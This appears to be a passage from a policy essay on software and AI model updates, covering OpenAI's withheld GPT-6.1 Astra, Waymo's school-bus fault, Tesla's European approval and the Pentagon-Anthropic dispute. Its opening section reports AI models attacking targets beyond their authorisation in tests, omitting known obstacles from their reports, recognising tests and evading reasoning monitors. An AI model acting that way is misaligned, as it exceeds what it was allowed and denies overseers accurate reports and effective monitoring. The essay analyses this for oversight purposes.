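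The version already in use was not clearly safe on this point either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when models faced a difficult or impossible task in a test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cyber tests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

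The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. But the two results show that "stays within its limits" covers more than one property, and that one test cannot measure them all.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for withholding 6.1. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether a model hides the obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. In passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The released model was therefore worse in this respect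 than the one it replaced, though the comparison with GPT-6 doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on 6.1.

The card also records that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses after finding that the model had become easier to trick. thezvi considers this only a partial repair. He is more worried that the model showed increased signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores could stay similar even if its behaviour outside tests got worse.

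OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of how often models respected warnings. Models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so comparing two versions' test results may be more reliable than relying on either version's failure rate. But this is one company's study of warnings, and it can't rule out that tests for deception make models look better than they are.

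OpenAI made a real commercial sacrifice by holding back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing might suggest renewed pressure to launch, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered its standard. OpenAI could help outsiders judge whether it did by publishing the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, with all three models' scores.

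### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who approved the change | The check that failed | How long the harm lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No sycophancy test; OpenAI overruled expert testers | About five days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Nobody, according to xAI | Somebody bypassed the review | About a day |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike's automated checker | Faulty checker and no staged rollout | File withdrawn in 78 minutes, repairs took days |
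| 737 MAX | Boeing's delegated unit and the FAA | Key FAA staff did not know of the enlarged system | Until the grounding, after two crashes |
| Hitomi | JAXA's ground team | No proper verification of the settings | Permanent |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld by OpenAI | None known to have failed | Not released |

These cases are not a fair sample of updates. CrowdStrike had sent out content files for years, but files that work don't usually get written up. If 95% of such files skipped a staged rollout, about 95% of the failures would involve files that skipped it, even if staging made no difference. The reason to think staging would have helped CrowdStrike is how the fault worked, not how many unstaged updates failed.

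Published failures also tend to be sudden and easy to see. Bio-creep, the gradual decline of a model over successive updates, may never lead to a case report in medicine, although it could harm more patients than a sudden failure that lasts a week. Successful checks are hard to find because a developer that quietly retrains a model before announcing it leaves no public record of having held anything back. The withholding of GPT-6.1 made the news because people were expecting the model.

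Staged rollout works well against faults that appear quickly and that somebody is measuring. It would have limited the CrowdStrike failure to a small group of computers. It would have done much less for GPT-4o, because OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users first and took their approval as a good sign. Rare faults are even harder to catch this way. Airlines flew the MAX for 17 months before the first crash, so a trial with a few aircraft would probably have ended without one. Hitomi was a single satellite, so the settings could only have been tried first in a simulator.

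A rollback also works only if the system can still receive it. ChatGPT and Grok run on their developers' servers, where the developers can restore an old version within hours. If a robotaxi or hospital device can't start after an update, people on site will have to repair it, much as in the CrowdStrike case. With AI agents, restoring the old model does not undo what the new one has already done, such as deleting files or breaking into another company's computers.

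A fault can also continue after it has been noticed. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has said the model was not GPT-6.1. When an agent can act many times a minute, whoever receives the alarm should be able to stop it immediately, without first getting approval from someone more senior.

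## Case reports of disputes between local operators and remote authorities

In most of the cases so far, the organisation that made a change could also reverse it. In the three disputes below, the people affected by an AI system either couldn't change it or feared somebody else would. A Texas school district wanted Waymo's robotaxis off the road during school hours. European countries had to decide whether to accept a Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might alter a model the armed forces relied on.

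### Waymo and the Austin schools

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, builds its driving software and runs the cars, so it is both developer and local operator. The Austin Independent School District only shares the road with Waymo's cars. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and cameras on the district's buses record cars that don't.

In August 2025, Waymo updated how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. Most of the fleet had the update by mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September.

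Waymo could easily have missed this fault in a staged rollout. The company linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If only 5% of the fleet had received the update, Waymo might have waited 12 weeks for the first citation.

The district didn't notice the problem at first either. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. That incident led the Austin district to review its own footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. At most 12 of these were due to the August update, according to Waymo's figures, so the rest probably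 had other causes.

Waymo sent a repair to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it told the district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in a letter that NHTSA has published, that five of the 19 violations had happened since then. Those five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early. They don't prove that the repair failed, because they all happened by 14 November, when some cars may not yet have received it.

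School Transportation News reports that the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 p.m. into the evening. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision and said the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

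Human drivers illegally pass the district's buses about 7,000 times a year, but they far outnumber Waymos, so a fair comparison would need the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

The district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). At least one of the later ones had a different cause from the August fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the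 car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, but a repair to the car's predictions could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards could have been much longer, so most incidents could have come after the repair even if they had become much rarer.

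NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report from the small news site Bot Mutiny. Schools were closed for part of that time.

### What the district could do

The district could report faults, but it had no power to approve, refuse or reverse an update, or to keep the cars away from its buses. The City of Austin explains that Texas cities may not regulate autonomous vehicles, because the state gives that job to its Department of Motor Vehicles.

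The department can restrict a company's operations or revoke its authorisation. But it began enforcing these rules and taking public complaints only around the start of June 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). That was more than six months after the district had asked for a halt. The Dallas Express reports that the department is also unlikely to act unless a car's behaviour could cause serious injury or death. Driving past children boarding a bus may well meet that standard, even if nobody is hurt.

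The district could also have Waymo fined. Under a city ordinance, notices of violations go to the car's registered owner, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Fining the owner for each car's violation is less suited to Waymo than to human drivers, because one software fault can affect thousands of cars.

The federal agencies were of limited use in the short term. NHTSA can order a recall, but an investigation takes months. The NTSB can't order anything, though companies usually adopt its recommendations, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, and so to end in early 2027.

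Waymo could also have returned the cars to the software they had before August while it worked on the repair. The older software may have been worse in other ways, but going back to it would have removed this fault without halting the service. Waymo's account of the recall mentions only the repair.

### Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) takes over many driving tasks while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take control. Existing rules did not cover all its functions, so Tesla needed an exemption as well as ordinary type approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined the system for more than 18 months and approved it on 10 April 2026.

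The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but EU law lets other countries accept it for their own roads. Seven had done so by October, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. A committee of the EU's member states can also approve the system for the whole EU if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's population between them, support it.

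A vote in favour would extend the Dutch approval to every member state, including those that voted against it. If there is no majority, RDW explains, the Dutch approval remains valid and other countries can keep deciding for themselves. If the European Commission formally refuses the exemption, RDW must withdraw its approval after six months.

Some Nordic officials doubted that Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD was enough for their own roads. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* quotes emails that Reuters obtained. A Finnish official asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. A Swedish official was surprised that the system could exceed the speed limit. A Danish official, by contrast, thought it had handled rush hour in Copenhagen very well. Finland's authority was still assessing the system for Finnish conditions in June, according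 to Traficom (2026).

RDW did its own testing. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours, some of them in extreme weather. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data.

Tesla's public evidence was weaker. The company compared cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. It had too few miles to compare crash rates, so it used measures such as hard braking and honking. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the difference in mileage made it impossible to compare crash rates.

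RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system without "any relevant incidents". This is some evidence that the system doesn't often cause minor crashes, but it is little evidence about deaths. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so ordinary cars would probably have had none over that distance either. RDW's wording also became more cautious. It called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems in April, and "at least as safe" in June.

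### Later versions and the pressure for a date

RDW also has to assess later changes to what it approved. In November it agreed to changes Tesla had requested, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The system could previously exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the new maximum is 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 80 km/h, the highest speed would fall from 120 km/h to 88 km/h.

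The Swedish official had objected to speeding months earlier, so Tesla may have made this change partly to win votes. If so, needing other countries' support led Tesla to improve the product even before the vote. But the change also means that RDW had originally approved a very generous margin.

RDW has temporarily required monthly reports instead of yearly ones, and it can order Tesla to take measures if the data show a problem. This gives RDW a better chance of noticing a bad update than a single test before approval would. But the countries that accepted the Dutch approval depend heavily on RDW to judge later changes.

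Tesla campaigned publicly for a quick decision. In November 2025 it announced that RDW had "committed" to granting approval in February 2026 and asked its followers to thank the regulator, according to Carscoops. RDW replied that Tesla was expected to demonstrate the system's safety by then, which was not a promise of approval. It also asked people to stop contacting its customer service. Tesla later named another date, and RDW replied that it would decide after reviewing the results. RDW granted approval in April.

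The private pressure is more worrying. In emails that Reuters obtained, Tesla's staff called the process "mission critical" for Tesla's management. Tesla also disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and RDW offered to reduce the depth of its review. RDW's list of tests is long, but it doesn't show whether RDW would have done more without this pressure. RDW told Reuters that it assesses every manufacturer objectively and independently. But as with the factories in Gujarat, a company that pays for its own review has some influence over how thorough the review is.

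The campaign spread to other countries. Elon Musk wrote that delay in France "will result in deaths". His argument would be serious if the system prevented crashes, but the evidence has not yet established that it does. Tesla owners emailed ministries in Sweden and Norway. Norway's road authority replied that it doesn't approve systems because they are popular.

*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval across the EU. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so its vote matters. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group that questioned the Dutch approval from the start, said in its *Q&A* (2026) at the beginning of the month that it expected a vote, possibly on 15 December.

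### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

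Part of the case concerned whether Anthropic could change or disable a model that the military was already using. The government argued that the company had kept an "operational veto". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). It also said the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

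*Anthropic issues military AI 'kill switch' warning*, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT reposted by torre.news, gives more of the company's filing and is consistent with the Axios report. Anthropic said that the model it supplied was "static", that its staff could not log in to the Pentagon's systems, and that it could not "push undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to a deployed model. On this account, Anthropic could prepare an update, but only the Pentagon could install it.

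On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court held that building restrictions into Claude through training already counted as manipulation under the procurement law, regardless of Anthropic's motives.

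Anthropic's technical argument and the court's ruling are compatible, because the company may be unable to alter a model already on a classified network but still able to decide how the next one behaves. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but it would miss improvements and repairs. It could test a new version before installing it, though a test might not reveal a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. A veto over installation therefore protects the Pentagon against sudden changes but doesn't let it choose how the model is trained.

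Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California had overturned a separate designation under a narrower law. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report. The appeals court did not dispute her conclusion, because the law it applied doesn't require a bad motive. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

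The Pentagon's leaders had the power to refuse Anthropic's product, but their own staff had to cope with the disruption of removing Claude. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Before the designation, ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into their models.

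### Retesting autonomous weapons after a change

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested again after any change made since their initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features still work. This includes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something, and tests of any new ways the software can behave. The requirement also covers changes in behaviour caused by machine learning, even if nobody has rewritten the code.

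A large change can also require a new review by senior officials, for example if the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets differ substantially from those they approved. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The rule makes the military responsible for retesting, so the military can't simply rely on the developer's assurance that an update is minor.

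But the directive covers weapons, not every AI system the armed forces use. A model that helps analysts summarise intelligence would generally fall outside it, even if a commander later relies on the summary to choose a target. Regression tests can also miss new kinds of fault, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-4o.

### Knowledge, power and harm

| | Waymo in Austin | Tesla in Europe | Claude at the Pentagon |
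|---|---|---|---|
| Who had local knowledge? | The district had bus footage, Waymo had driving data | National authorities knew their own roads, Tesla had most of the driving data | The Pentagon and its staff |
| Who could install an update? | Waymo | Tesla, with RDW's agreement for changes that affect the approval | The Pentagon |
| Who could stop the system? | Waymo at once, NHTSA through a recall, Texas once it began enforcement | RDW, and other countries on their own roads until an EU-wide approval | The Pentagon |
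| Who bore the harm? | Mainly schoolchildren | Drivers and other road users | Staff who lost a tool, people affected by military decisions, and Anthropic financially |

The children endangered by the robotaxi service in Austin gained nothing from it. Tesla owners accept some of the risk in return for convenience, but cyclists and pedestrians don't get that choice. The Pentagon had the most control over its system, yet it was the only one of these bodies to remove a system completely. Controlling what gets installed doesn't settle a dispute over what the developer has already built in.

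### Would a local right of refusal have helped?

A right to refuse updates would have done little to help Austin's school district. Nobody knew in August 2025 that Waymo's update would cause problems around school buses, so the district would have had no reason to reject it. By November the district had grounds to distrust Waymo's software, but refusing the next update would have kept cars with a known fault on the road.

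The district made a more useful request, asking Waymo to halt service while children were using school buses. If Waymo had agreed on 20 November, it would probably have avoided the four further violations the district counted by late January. But people in Austin would have lost the service for more than eight hours each school day. Some would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Without comparable rates of illegal passing for Waymo and human drivers, it is impossible to know whether a halt would have made the children safer overall.

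The district and Waymo both had a biased view of this trade-off, because the district would not lose fares during a halt and Waymo's executives would not be in danger if the cars kept running. As in the delegation models, a limited local power might have been a good compromise. After several documented violations, the district could have had the power to bar the cars from its bus stops for two weeks. The state could then have extended or ended the halt after examining both sides' data. This would have protected the children sooner than a federal investigation could, without letting each school district write permanent rules for robotaxis.

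Local refusal had a clearer benefit in Europe, because Dutch drivers produced evidence about the system while Finland waited, much as the first cars do in a staged rollout. Finland still needed its own winter tests, since even a perfect Dutch record would not show how the software handles ice. The harm from waiting depends on whether the system prevents crashes, and Finland would have to find that out too.

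But the same power to refuse could do harm once a country has accepted the system. A country that accepted the April version but refused November's changes could leave its Teslas driving 50% over the speed limit. It would make more sense to let countries refuse a new capability but not a repair that only makes the existing system safer.

Local operators already miss many repairs, even though they have no formal right to refuse them. Many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's older sepsis model, and many owners never took their recalled cars to a workshop. Most of these cases were probably due to cost or inattention rather than a considered objection. If operators are given a right of refusal, safety repairs should therefore be installed by default unless the operator objects and gives a reason.

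An example with invented numbers shows how selective an operator would need to be. Suppose that 5 of 100 updates introduce a serious fault, 20 repair one, and all these faults are equally harmful. An operator that refused one update in ten at random would, on average, avoid half a fault but miss two repairs. To avoid more faults than it left unrepaired, it would have to be more than four times as likely to refuse a faulty update as a repair. A hospital that tests new versions silently on its own patients might manage this, but a school district could not do so before installation because it sees only how the cars behave on the road.

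Developers can also make it less dangerous for operators to refuse updates by releasing repairs separately. Waymo's November update contained the repair for the August fault and other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses. An operator that distrusted one of those changes would have had to reject the repair too. Separate releases require the developer to do more testing, and some repairs depend on other changes, but an operator could then accept an urgent repair without the rest of the update.
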